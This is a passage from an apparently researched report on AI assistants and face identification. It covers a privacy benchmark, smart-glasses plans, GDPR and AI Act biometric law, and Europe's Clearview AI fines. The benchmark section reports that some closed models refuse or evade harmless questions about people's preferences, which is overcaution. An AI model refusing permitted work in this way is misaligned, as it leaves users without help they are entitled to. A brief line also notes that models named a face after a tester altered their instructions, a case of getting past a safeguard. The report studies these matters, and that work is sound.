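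Current models may not be good enough for this, though. They are still mediocre at comparing faces, and Bao and colleagues found that a famous scene can lead models to name someone whose face is no longer in it. An assistant that makes this mistake could tell a user that a doctored picture is genuine. For now, a reader would be unwise to rely on an assistant's answer, though the critics are right that the refusal blocks a useful task.

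### When the user has already supplied the name

Family photos should be an easy case. If a woman shows an assistant two photographs of her brother and asks whether he is in a holiday picture, the answer doesn't tell her a name she didn't already know.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *MMPB*, tested 23 vision-language models on requests like this. Their benchmark has 10,017 questions about 50 people, 20 animals, 25 objects and 16 characters. Each test worked as follows:

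1. The researchers introduced the person, animal, object or character under a placeholder name, using either a one-sentence description or two pictures.
2. They either went straight to the question or first held ten turns of unrelated conversation.
3. They showed the model a new picture and asked a multiple-choice question, such as whether the person was in it or what she was wearing. For people, they also listed likes and dislikes and asked, for example, which activity the person would enjoy.

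These are the scores without the unrelated conversation:

| Model | Introduced by description | Introduced by pictures | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 49.1% | −17.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.8% | 40.4% | −28.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% | 15.8% | −21.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.5% | 66.4% | −0.1 |
| Average of all 23 models | 63.8% | 57.8% | −6.0 |

About four in five questions had two possible answers and the rest had four, so random guessing would score roughly 45%. When pictures introduced the subject, GPT-4o scored barely above that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored far below it, which suggests that it often didn't choose an answer. Kim and colleagues noticed that it tended to describe the picture instead.

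The scores cover animals and objects too, so they don't measure refusals directly. To measure refusals, the researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "Unknown". All the closed models except Gemini gave evasive answers, mostly about people. The highest count was 2,237 out of 7,501 questions about people, or 30%. The counts leave out replies like those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which avoided the question without using a stock phrase.

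Lack of ability is unlikely to explain the whole gap between closed and open models. On average, closed models scored higher than open ones at recognising animals (73.4% to 69.2%) but lower at recognising people (68.9% to 74.3%). They fell further behind on questions about people's preferences (37.0% to 52.8%). You don't need to recognise a woman's face to work out that someone who likes yoga would enjoy a yoga class, so refusing such a question doesn't protect her privacy.

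The benchmark probably overstates the problem for a real family album. Most of the faces in it came from film portraits, and a model may be more likely to refuse when it recognises a famous actor than when it is shown somebody's brother. Kim and colleagues also tested models that developers have since replaced. In *MultiPriv*'s later test, Claude Sonnet 4 usually matched a face to one of several supplied identities.

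Privacy is an argument for refusing even here, because the assistant can't tell whether the man is the user's brother. He could be someone she photographed on a train and now wants to find in pictures of a protest. But she would need to have the protest pictures herself, and the assistant wouldn't tell her his name.

### Naming only well-known people

One narrower rule would let assistants name famous people who hadn't opted out, as Google's celebrity recognition tool did. OpenAI considered this in 2023. The rule would let an assistant name Obama, and Turing too if it covered dead people.

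A reply in the forum thread raised the main objection to letting assistants name public figures, asking "where does one draw the line at who is a prominent public figure?" and concluding that the safest policy was to name nobody. That seems too quick, since OpenAI's Model Spec already treats a mayor differently from a private person when someone asks for a phone number. A developer could start by allowing identification only of people on a published list of heads of government, members of national parliaments and well-known people who died decades ago. The list would leave out actors and athletes, along with private people who go viral, such as a teacher in a popular video.

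A list doesn't stop a model from mistaking a stranger for someone on it. Rubab and colleagues found that when CLIP had to avoid this mistake, it also named far fewer of the celebrities on the list. Even a 1% error rate would produce 10,000 wrong names from a million photographs of strangers. Newer models may do better, but the developer would have to show this before relaxing the rule.

An opt-out helps a film star with an agent more than someone who is only slightly famous. The less famous person would have to discover that the assistant recognised her before she could ask it to stop.

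### Naming only enrolled people

Another rule would limit recognition to people who had agreed to let the user enroll them. Meta has described something close to this for its smart glasses. In July 2026, its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that blind people's most common request was "who's in the room with me?" and that they meant people they knew, according to Social Media Today's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*. He added that veterans with brain injuries wanted help remembering who they were talking to. Bosworth has a commercial interest in the glasses, but his account fits the earlier research on what blind people want in public places.

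Hindustan Times' *Meta Is Flooding the Market With Smartglasses* reports that under his proposal, a wearer who met someone would say "remember this person". The glasses would store the face in encrypted form on the wearer's own device and recognise it at the next meeting. There would be no central database, and the glasses would not identify strangers.

The weak point is consent. If the wearer says "this is David, remember this person", the device has the wearer's permission but not David's. David may have told the wearer his name without agreeing to have a template of his face stored. Meta could require him to approve the request on his own phone, but that would be awkward at a party and impossible for someone without a phone. It would also be hard to know what counted as consent from a child or someone with dementia.

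The glasses would also have to examine the faces of people who had never consented, because they can't tell whether someone is enrolled without checking. Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate* reports that Meta's unreleased software also cropped faces it couldn't recognise and stored them on the device for later processing. A strict version of the rule would require deleting those faces immediately.

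Enrolment is the most promising of the narrower rules because it gives blind users much of what they ask for without telling anyone a stranger's name. But a company's promise isn't enough to make it safe, and outsiders would need a way to check that the company kept it. According to Constantin, WIRED found the software on 50 million phones after Meta had said that it "does not exist". Meta's spokesman called WIRED's reporting "shoddy", and a month later Bosworth confirmed that the company was considering the feature.

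### An exception for accessibility

Be My AI's detailed descriptions suggest that blind users already get some special treatment. An exception for names would go a step further.

An exception for blind users would be hard to protect from misuse. Be My AI is available to anyone with an iPhone, an Android phone or a Windows computer. If it named strangers, a stalker could install it and claim to be blind. The company could ask for medical proof, but checking a million users would be expensive and would shut out blind people who lacked the paperwork. Proof of blindness also wouldn't show what someone planned to do with a name.

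Some disability advocates worry that companies will use the exception to get everyone else to accept face recognition. Ariana Aboulafia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, told Mother Jones (*Is Meta using disabled people to promote its glasses?*, 2026) that some companies had used disability rights "as a Trojan horse" for tools that threaten privacy. She pointed out that disabled people could lose privacy too. Insurers, for instance, have hired private investigators to watch people who claim disability benefits, and a tool that identifies people from their faces would make that easier.

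Meta's behaviour gives this worry some support. MacRumors reports that the company had planned to release Name Tag to the general public after introducing it at the conference for the blind. Bosworth told his interviewer, "You'd use it", and talked about forgetting people's names at parties.

The benefits to disabled people are still real. Noah Currier, a quadriplegic veterans' advocate whose organisation has worked with Meta on the glasses for about three years, told Mother Jones that he thought the positives outweighed the negatives. An exception could cover only people the user had enrolled. Someone who lied about being blind would then get only names he had already entered, so the developer would have much less need to verify that users are blind.

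## Whether naming a face is biometric processing under European law

Most of the narrower rules that critics propose would have an assistant examine every face it sees to find the few it may name. In the European Union, that examination could itself be illegal, even if the assistant then declines to answer. Its legality depends on whether naming a face counts as processing biometric data under a law that legislators finished in 2016, years before chatbots could analyze photographs.

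The relevant law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Before it, some national authorities had their own frameworks for biometric systems and asked whether each use was proportionate to its aim. The AI Now Institute (2023) calls the outcomes of that test unpredictable. The GDPR added a definition of biometric data and a ban on certain uses of it, both of which apply in every member state.

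The GDPR covers companies with an establishment in the EU, wherever the person in the picture lives. Most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, so a European user's question about a picture of Barack Obama can fall under the GDPR. For the most serious breaches, Article 83(5) allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This ceiling doesn't rise with the number of faces, unlike damages in Illinois. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million.

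### The definition and the ban

Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm" their unique identification. Article 9(1) forbids processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", unless one of the exceptions in Article 9(2) applies.

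The definition of biometric data depends on what the data make possible, while the ban on processing them depends on what someone uses them for. For example, an engineer who computes face templates only to measure how fast the software runs has produced biometric data, but isn't trying to identify anyone.

Recital 51, in the GDPR's preamble, adds that photographs are not automatically special-category data, the sensitive data that Article 9 protects. A photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it "through a specific technical means" that allows identification or authentication. Without this limit, a company that stored family albums would need an Article 9 exception for every face in them.

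The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020) combine these provisions into three criteria:

1. **Nature of the data.** The data relate to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.
2. **Means of processing.** The data result from specific technical processing, which the EDPB takes to involve measuring the characteristic.
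3. **Purpose.** Someone uses the data to identify a person uniquely.

Two of the EDPB's examples show how much the ban depends on purpose. It doesn't cover a shop whose cameras estimate customers' age and gender to choose an advertisement, as long as the shop doesn't create templates to identify people. It does cover a shop that recognises a returning customer to show her more advertisements, even if the shop never learns her name. Identifying someone uniquely can therefore mean, in law, recognising the same person again without knowing who she is.

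### The three criteria applied to an assistant

These guidelines are the closest official guide to what an assistant may do, though the EDPB wrote them for cameras and they don't bind the courts. A face is a physical characteristic, so any method that relies on the face meets the first criterion. The table covers the other two criteria and adds contextual identification for comparison.

| What the assistant does | Specific technical processing of the face? | Purpose of identifying someone? | Does the Article 9 ban on biometric data apply? |
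|---|---|---|---|
| Names a face from training | Disputed | Yes, if it answers "Who is this?" | Probably |
| Compares two pictures of faces | Disputed | Usually | Probably |
| Sends a face to a face search engine | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Reads a conference banner and searches for the speakers | No | Yes | No |

A developer could argue that its model never measures a face, even when it names one from training. The model turns blocks of pixels into numbers in the same way whatever they show, and it computes no face template. If such general processing counted as "specific", every photograph sent to an assistant would become a biometric scan, which Recital 51 rules out.

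The reply is that processing can be specific even if the software also does other things. If a model can name Obama from a plain portrait, something it computed from his face must distinguish him from other people, as a face template does. Rubab and colleagues' results support this reply. They converted face templates into CLIP's format, and the conversion worked well enough to suggest that templates and CLIP's own numbers hold much of the same information about a face.

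The reply seems stronger when the user asks for a name and the model gives one. If the user asks only about the lamp, the developer has the better argument, although the model may have turned the same pixels into the same numbers. Processing the same photograph could therefore be forbidden in one conversation but not in another. No European court appears to have ruled on this.

A regulator would also have to show that the name came from the face and not from the rest of the scene. Bao and colleagues' results suggest this would be hard with a famous picture.

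A developer could argue that Article 9 doesn't cover comparing two pictures, because it only bans processing biometric data in order to identify someone. If an assistant only says that two pictures show the same woman, nobody learns who she is. Recital 51 mentions both identification and authentication, but Article 9 mentions only identification, so the legislators may have meant to leave authentication out of the ban.

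The EDPB reads the law differently. It applies Article 9 both to the shop with the returning customer and to an airport that checks passengers' faces against templates they registered earlier. The European Commission's plan to create an exception for some biometric verification also suggests that the ban already covers verification, since the Commission would hardly need an exception otherwise. But not every comparison is an attempt to identify someone. For example, a father who asks which grandparent his baby looks like already knows who everyone is.

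**Using a face search tool.** A face search engine matches face templates to find a person, so it meets all three criteria. Deleting the uploaded picture's template straight away doesn't change this. The EDPB considers a shop's temporary templates unlawful without consent even if the shop deletes them as quickly as possible. In Clayton Zellmer's case against Facebook, the American court left open whether immediate deletion makes a difference.

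If the assistant's developer chose the search tool, connected it to the model and built the feature that reports the result, it may share responsibility with the search company. The developer might say that it only passes the picture on, as a web browser would, and that the search company does the biometric work, but this is a weak defence when the developer made those choices.

If the assistant reads the words on the banner and enters them into a text-only search tool, nobody has measured a face. The speaker's name is still personal data, so the developer needs a legal basis under Article 6, but not an exception for biometric data.

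### Consent and faces that people publish

Where the ban applies, the company needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9(2). The first exception is explicit consent, which is as hard to get from strangers in a photograph as it is under Illinois law.

Article 9(2)(e) makes another exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that this exception depends on whether the person intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to the general public. A senator who puts a captioned portrait on her website seems to meet this test.

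However, she published a photograph, and under Recital 51 a photograph isn't biometric data until someone processes it in a particular way. On a strict reading, she has never made biometric data public. But hardly anyone publishes their own face template, so on this reading the exception would cover almost no faces. A court could reasonably accept or reject it.

The woman at the lectern has a clearer case against the developer, because it was the conference that published her picture. Under the EDPB's guidelines, walking into a camera's range doesn't make someone's sensitive data public. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) cites its ChatGPT taskforce, which wrote that year that data aren't "manifestly" public merely because anyone can access them.

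The remaining exceptions are narrower. Article 9(2)(c) allows processing necessary to protect someone's vital interests when that person can't consent, which might cover a paramedic who needs to identify an unconscious passenger. Article 85 lets member states exempt journalism from parts of the GDPR, so some countries might allow a reporter to ask an assistant which politician is in a picture while others might not.

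### What a refusal changes

A refusal affects the third criterion, purpose. If a developer trains its model not to say who people are and tests whether this works, it can argue that it processes faces only to describe pictures. The developer is then in a similar position to the shop that estimates age and gender without identifying anyone. *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, likewise treats a picture of a face as ordinary personal data if it is not processed to identify someone.

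Refusing therefore gives a developer more legal protection in Europe than under the 2020 ruling in Illinois, where the court considered only whether a company could use its scans to identify people. Under Article 9, the ability to identify people is much less of a problem if the developer doesn't use it and tries to stop others from using it.

A written rule alone would not show the developer's purpose. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 named Obama in 2025 after a tester changed the instructions. If the developer knew that many users did this, a regulator could doubt that it was processing faces only to describe them.

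Descriptions can also break Article 9, because it protects data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health. The EDPB says footage of someone in a wheelchair isn't automatically special-category data, but that the ban applies if someone processes footage to deduce such data. An assistant that guesses a stranger's ethnicity could therefore break the rule without identifying her. This gives legal support to GPT-4V's refusal to infer race, but not to its refusal to infer age, which Article 9 doesn't list.

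Another EDPB example, in which a hotel uses face recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives, is directly relevant to whether an assistant could name only famous people. The VIPs have all given explicit consent, but the EDPB considers the system unlawful unless every other guest on camera has consented too, because the system has to examine their faces to check whether they are VIPs.

An assistant that named only senators would have a similar problem. Each time someone asked who a stranger in a picture was, the model would have to try to recognise her before it could tell that she wasn't a senator. Smart glasses that recognised only enrolled friends would likewise have to check everyone in the room. This need to check everyone is a legal argument for refusing to name anyone.

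The comparison fits the glasses, which would compute a template for each face, better than it fits a chat assistant. A vision-language model processes every picture the same way whether or not it has a list of people it may name, and it keeps no template of the stranger's face. But a developer that lets the model name senators can no longer say it never processes faces to identify people.

### Faces in the training data

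A refusal comes too late to affect how the developer trained the model. Captioned photographs of people are personal data, so collecting them and training on them requires a legal basis whatever the finished assistant says. Developers can try to rely on "legitimate interest", which the EDPB assesses in three steps:

1. The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a conversational assistant can qualify.
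2. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not override the developer's interest.

The second step could be awkward for a developer whose assistant refuses to name anyone, because a regulator might ask why the developer didn't blur the faces or remove the names from the captions before training. The developer could answer that a model needs faces in its training data to describe expressions, and names to understand the news, but this doesn't explain why the faces and names have to be paired.

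In the third step, the EDPB considers what people could reasonably expect. The woman at the lectern might expect colleagues to look at the conference's photographs. Whether she would expect a company to train a model on them depends partly on where the pictures appeared, what privacy settings the site offered, and whether she knew they were online.

The Court of Justice has also held that if a company collects sensitive and other data in bulk and can't separate them at the time of collection, the Article 9 ban covers the whole set when it contains a single sensitive item and no exception applies. Under Recital 51, ordinary photographs of faces might not trigger this rule. But a large collection from the web will almost certainly include captions about people's illnesses, religion or politics, so the ruling is a problem for nearly every model trained on such data, including models that can't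 read images.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

The link between Obama's face and his name remains in the model's weights even if it never appears in the model's output. European authorities disagree about whether such links are personal data.

The EDPB addressed the question for AI models in general in December 2024, at the request of the Irish authority. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could, by any means reasonably likely to be used, extract personal data about people in the training set or obtain it through queries.

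A model that names Obama from a portrait would probably fail this test, since "Who is this?" is an ordinary query. Refusals count in the developer's favour to the extent that they withstand attempts to get around them, such as a change of instructions. The developer of an open-weight model is in the weakest position, because anyone with a copy can try to train the refusals away. However, the opinion doesn't discuss faces, and it expressly excludes special-category data from its analysis.

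A few months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) had argued that language models store no personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". It learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about anyone called Mia Müller. Extracting training text from a model usually takes a deliberate attack, which requires expertise and access to the original training data and may be illegal. Under the Court of Justice's case law, data aren't personal if identifying someone would take disproportionate effort or illegal means.

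The Hamburg authority was writing about text, and the second half of its argument applies poorly to faces. A user can test whether a model can name Obama with just a photograph and one sentence, then check the answer against a newspaper. The first half applies better, since nobody could open the weights and find a record labelled "Obama".

The two authorities would also interpret Ma and colleagues' unlearning experiment differently, because its evidence that the private answers survived refusal training came from a membership inference attack. The Hamburg authority says such attacks reveal only what the training data contained, not what the model stores. The EDPB includes membership inference among the reasons to be cautious about calling a model anonymous.

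*Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It argues that a language model contains only the few personal data it memorised because they appeared often in training, and that a prompt is needed to retrieve them. This fits what researchers have found about faces better than either of the other views. The weights would contain the link between Obama's face and his name, but probably no such link for the woman at the lectern.

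The disagreement matters most when someone asks a developer to erase her data. If the model's weights contain that data, the developer may have to change the model itself, which the unlearning methods Ma and colleagues tested did badly. If the Hamburg authority is right, her rights cover only the assistant's inputs and outputs, so the developer could perhaps satisfy her request by stopping the assistant from ever naming her. Both authorities accept that a person's name in a reply is personal data.

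### The user, the developer and the business customer

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the person or company that decides why and how to process personal data. A man who photographs a stranger and asks an assistant for her name helps decide both. But Article 2(2)(c) exempts people who process data for purely personal or household activities.

The EDPB interprets this exemption narrowly, following two rulings of the Court of Justice. The exemption covers a tourist who shows holiday videos to friends, but not someone who publishes personal data online for anyone to see, or someone whose home security camera constantly records a public street. The man on the train might therefore be exempt if he keeps the woman's name to himself, but not if he posts it with her picture. For private cameras, the EDPB also considers whether the user knows the people filmed and how the filming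 could harm them. If a court applied these factors to him, he could lose the exemption before he posts anything.

The man's household exemption doesn't cover the developer. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means of processing personal data for household activities. When the user is exempt, the developer may be the only party a regulator can fine, so the developer has a strong reason to make a consumer app refuse to name faces.

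When a business builds its own product on a model, it usually decides why personal data is processed, which makes it the controller. The developer often acts as its "processor" and has fewer duties. A company that wanted to recognise its own staff could ask them for explicit consent and offer an alternative to those who said no. The GDPR therefore doesn't require a developer to turn away every such customer. Anthropic's and Amazon's written rules make no exception for customers who have consent, so European law alone doesn't explain how broad these rules are.

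### Wrong names and dead people

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. This duty covers all personal data, including names that a model guesses from context, so it applies even if naming a face is not biometric processing.

When Mistral's model misidentified Priscilla Chan as Sheryl Sandberg in the 2025 test, it produced a false statement about both women. A wrong name is still personal data. The EDPB notes that people may get inaccurate personal data from a model, since the model infers the data statistically. Either woman could ask for a correction, but the model has no entry for the developer to correct. If the developer blocked the name "Sheryl Sandberg" in replies, users couldn't ask about Sandberg herself.

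A developer might argue in its defence that the assistant offers guesses and warns users that they may be wrong. Accuracy under Article 5(1)(d) is assessed in light of the purpose of the processing, so a clearly labelled guess might be acceptable where a confident statement isn't. A developer whose assistant refuses to name faces doesn't need this defence.

Under Recital 27, the GDPR doesn't apply to the dead, though member states can make their own rules. In most cases, then, it doesn't prevent an assistant from naming Alan Turing from his face. But as with the hotel's guests, the model would have to try to recognise living people as well in order to find the dead. A museum that wants names for portraits painted before 1900 has an easier case, because none of the sitters can still be alive.

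### The EU AI Act

The EU also has a separate law for AI systems, the AI Act of 2024. Under its Recital 14, "biometric data" should be read in light of the GDPR's definition (European Commission, *Recital 14*). But Article 3(35) defines biometric *identification* more narrowly, as automatically recognising human features to establish a person's identity by comparing their biometric data with other people's data in a database.

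A face search engine clearly performs biometric identification as the AI Act defines it. A model that names Barack Obama from what it learned in training does so only if its weights count as a database. The weights let the model match a face to a name, as a database would, but nobody can list the people in them or look someone up, so the definition probably doesn't fit. The reply "That is Barack Obama" could therefore involve biometric processing under the GDPR without being biometric identification under the AI Act.

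The same distinction affects Article 5(1)(e), which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The ban probably doesn't cover developers of vision-language models, who also scrape pictures on a huge scale but use them to train a model, not to build a searchable index of faces. It would cover a developer that built such an index from the web for its assistant to search, even if the assistant refused most requests.

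The act also imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on high-risk systems. Annex III counts "remote" biometric identification as high-risk, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparison with a database. It excludes systems that only verify that someone is who she claims to be. An assistant with a face search tool could be high-risk if its provider intended people to use it to identify strangers. A provider that forbids this use and trains its model to refuse has a good argument that its assistant isn't high-risk. For businesses that use remote identification, Article 14(5) generally requires at least two people to check a match before anyone acts on it, which would be hard to arrange during a chat.

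These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament announced its approval of a set of simplifications on 16 June 2026 (*AI Act*, 2026), and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted them on 29 June. According to Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage*, they are now in force and postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into products. Remote biometric identification is on the stand-alone list.

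### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Mondaq's *Digital omnibus* describes two new exceptions to the Article 9 ban. One would allow biometric data to be used to verify someone's identity, provided the data remain under that person's sole control. This would suit a phone that unlocks with its owner's face, but not an assistant that identifies a stranger or compares two pictures of her, because she doesn't control the data in either case.

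The other exception would allow special-category data in the development and operation of AI systems, under certain conditions. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* summarises a revised draft from earlier in 2026, which would exclude data that developers collect through prompts. A photograph uploaded to a chat would presumably be excluded too. If erasing sensitive data from a model took disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the developer would have to protect the data against further processing.

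Under this draft wording, a developer that couldn't remove the link between a face and a name without rebuilding its model might be allowed to keep the link as long as nobody used it. Training the model to refuse is one way to try to prevent that use, so a refusal that is now voluntary could become part of what makes the model lawful. The final text may differ.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the Council added safeguards to both exceptions.

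Accounts differ on whether the Council also wants to change the definition of personal data. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says the Council would keep the definition and add a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a name. According to The Paypers, the privacy group noyb says the text narrows the definition. Both could be right if the wording stays the same but Article 25a reduces what the definition covers in practice.

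Under Article 25a, the same data could be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A developer might then argue that a stranger's photograph isn't personal data for the developer, because its model can't recognise her. That argument would be hard to win while anyone can upload the same photograph to PimEyes.

Negotiations on the final text can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its position, which it had not done by 24 November 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that rates members on privacy. Until Parliament and the Council agree, the 2016 ban on using biometric data to identify people remains unchanged.

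## What European regulators punished Clearview AI for

Between 2021 and 2024, authorities in seven European countries ruled against Clearview AI, an American company that built a face search engine from photographs on the web and sells searches to police forces. Their fines add up to about €105 million. These rulings are the nearest precedents for AI assistants, since no European authority appears to have fined a developer for letting an assistant name a face. Some of the authorities' objections were to matching faces, which an assistant can decline to do. They also objected to how Clearview got the photographs, and a developer can't address that by training its model to refuse.

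### How Clearview's search engine works

Much of what is publicly known about the system comes from Clearview's chief lawyer, Jack Mulcaire, who gave evidence to a British tribunal in 2022. The findings appear in the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a later ruling in the same case:

1. Programs called scrapers visit public web pages and copy the images. They also copy the page's address, any text beside the image and, on social media, the name and description on the profile.
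2. Software looks for faces and discards pictures without one.
3. A recognition algorithm computes a face template for each face.
4. Clearview stores similar templates close together, which makes searches faster. The parties called this step indexing.
5. A customer uploads a photograph. Clearview computes a template from it and returns the pictures with the most similar templates, along with links to their sources.

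Clearview gives customers links to web pages where a person's photo appears, but doesn't name the person. Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, noted in its *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022) that customers identify the person themselves by opening the links. It fined the company anyway. An assistant that refused to name a woman in a photo but returned a link to her staff page would be doing much the same thing.

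The scrapers don't get past passwords or privacy settings. Clearview's own scraper also skips websites that use a robots.txt file, a set of instructions for automated visitors, to keep search engines out, but its contractors' scrapers ignored these files. CNIL, the French data protection authority, found in its *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) that Clearview collected pictures of children as well as adults.

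Clearview's database grew throughout the investigations. The company's website first listed 3 billion images and later more than 10 billion, and press reports put the total at about 20 billion by April 2022. The Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) puts it at over 30 billion by the time of the Dutch decision in May 2024. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that the company now claims more than 60 billion.

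### The decisions

The table includes a Swedish fine on the police for using Clearview. Article numbers refer to the GDPR or its nearly identical British version.

| Authority | Date | Fine | Order | Breaches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | January 2021 | None | Delete one complainant's face template | Biometric processing without consent |
| Sweden (against the police) | February 2021 | 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000 | Train staff; try to have the data sent to Clearview erased | Swedish law on police data |
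| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and processing data in Italy; appoint an EU representative | Unlawful processing of biometric and location data, among others |
| United Kingdom | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800, about €9 million | Stop collecting UK residents' data and delete it; offer no service to UK customers | Articles 5, 6, 9, 14–17, 21, 22 and 35 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in Greece and delete it | Unlawful processing of biometric data, among others |
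| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and delete it | Articles 6, 12, 15, 17 and 31 |
| France | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million | None | Failure to show compliance with the 2022 order |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete one complainant's data; appoint an EU representative | Articles 5, 6, 9 and 27 |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations, with further penalties of up to €5.1 million | Articles 5, 6, 9, 12, 14, 15 and 27 |

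The Hamburg and Austrian orders each protected one person. The Hamburg order required Clearview to delete the complainant's template, but everyone else in the city would have had to complain separately. The Italian, British, Greek, French and Dutch orders each covered everyone in the regulator's country.

Sweden's data protection authority acted against the police, who had used Clearview, rather than against the company. It applied the national law on police data because the GDPR doesn't cover police use of personal data to fight crime. The Dutch authority later warned Dutch organisations that they would break the law if they used Clearview, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*.

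Italy, Greece and France probably each imposed the maximum fine, which is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. The 4% cap is higher only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Clearview wouldn't tell the CNIL its turnover, but the CNIL cited press reports that the company was worth €130 million in early 2021. The Dutch total is higher, presumably because the authority added up fines for separate breaches.

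Several national authorities fined Clearview separately because it has no office in the EU. When a company has one, the authority in the country of its main office normally leads cross-border cases. The CNIL decided that this arrangement didn't apply to Clearview, so each national authority could act alone. An AI developer with its European headquarters in Ireland would more likely face a single case led by the Irish authority. The fine could still be far larger than all of Clearview's combined, because 4% of the developer's turnover might be several hundred million euros.

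### The French decision

The CNIL began investigating after people complained in 2020 that they had trouble getting Clearview to show them their data or delete it. In November 2021 it ordered the company to comply with the law within two months. Clearview didn't respond to the order or to two reminders. It filed no defence and sent nobody to the hearing in October 2022. The decision is less useful as a precedent because the committee heard no arguments for Clearview's side.

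Article 6 of the GDPR lists six possible legal grounds for processing personal data. The only one that could apply to Clearview was its "legitimate interests", because it hadn't asked the people in the photographs for consent, had no contract with them, and wasn't carrying out a legal duty, performing a public task or saving anyone's life.

The CNIL saw Clearview's interest as purely commercial, even though its customers were police. It weighed that interest against how much the company gathered about each person. One search could collect someone's photographs from social media, an employer's website and a newspaper, and the pages where they appeared could reveal the person's tastes, politics or religion. Clearview also held a template of each person's face that could distinguish them from everyone else. It had this data on several million people in France.

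The committee then asked what those people could have expected. Someone who posts a holiday photograph knows that strangers may look at it, but she doesn't expect a company she has never dealt with to put it into face recognition software that most people have never heard of. The CNIL concluded that the intrusion was out of proportion to Clearview's interest and that the company had no legal basis for any of the processing.

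Clearview mishandled requests from people who wanted to see or delete their data. One woman asked for her data through a representative. The company told her to use its online platform, then asked for a photograph and proof of identity, although she had already supplied a photograph and enough information to identify her. It answered only after seven letters and more than four months, and sent just the search results and a link to its privacy policy, without the other information that Article 15 of the GDPR requires. The policy also limited people to two requests a year, covering only the previous 12 months of data. Clearview did not answer a separate request to erase data, although it was obliged to delete the data because it had no legal basis for processing it.

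**Biometric data and notice.** The CNIL described the templates as sensitive data under Article 9 but didn't find a separate breach of that article or of the duty to inform people under Article 14, most likely because the CNIL's 2021 order hadn't raised either point. The Dutch authority found both breaches and also found that Clearview had left two access requests unanswered, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

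A regulator can punish a company for collecting photographs of faces without first deciding whether it broke the ban on biometric identification. But the CNIL considered Clearview's collection so intrusive partly because of the biometric templates. Its committee also judged the scraping, the templates and the searches together, because they all served to market one search engine, so it didn't rule on scraping alone.

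### Whether European law reaches an American company

Clearview's main defence has been that European authorities have no power over it. Under Article 3(2)(b), the GDPR covers a company outside the EU if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. Clearview says it has no office or customers there and monitors nobody.

The CNIL answered that a search result amounts to a profile of someone's behaviour. It shows what the person posts and where they appear, and Clearview estimated that about 2% of the images came with location data in early 2022. A customer who repeats the search a year later can see what has changed.

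Clearview did appeal the British fine in June 2022, the month after the ICO imposed it. Five British police organisations had tried the service in 2019 and 2020, running 721 searches, but Clearview had no British customers when it was fined.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview. It accepted that the processing related to monitoring people in Britain, but decided that the law didn't apply because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies.

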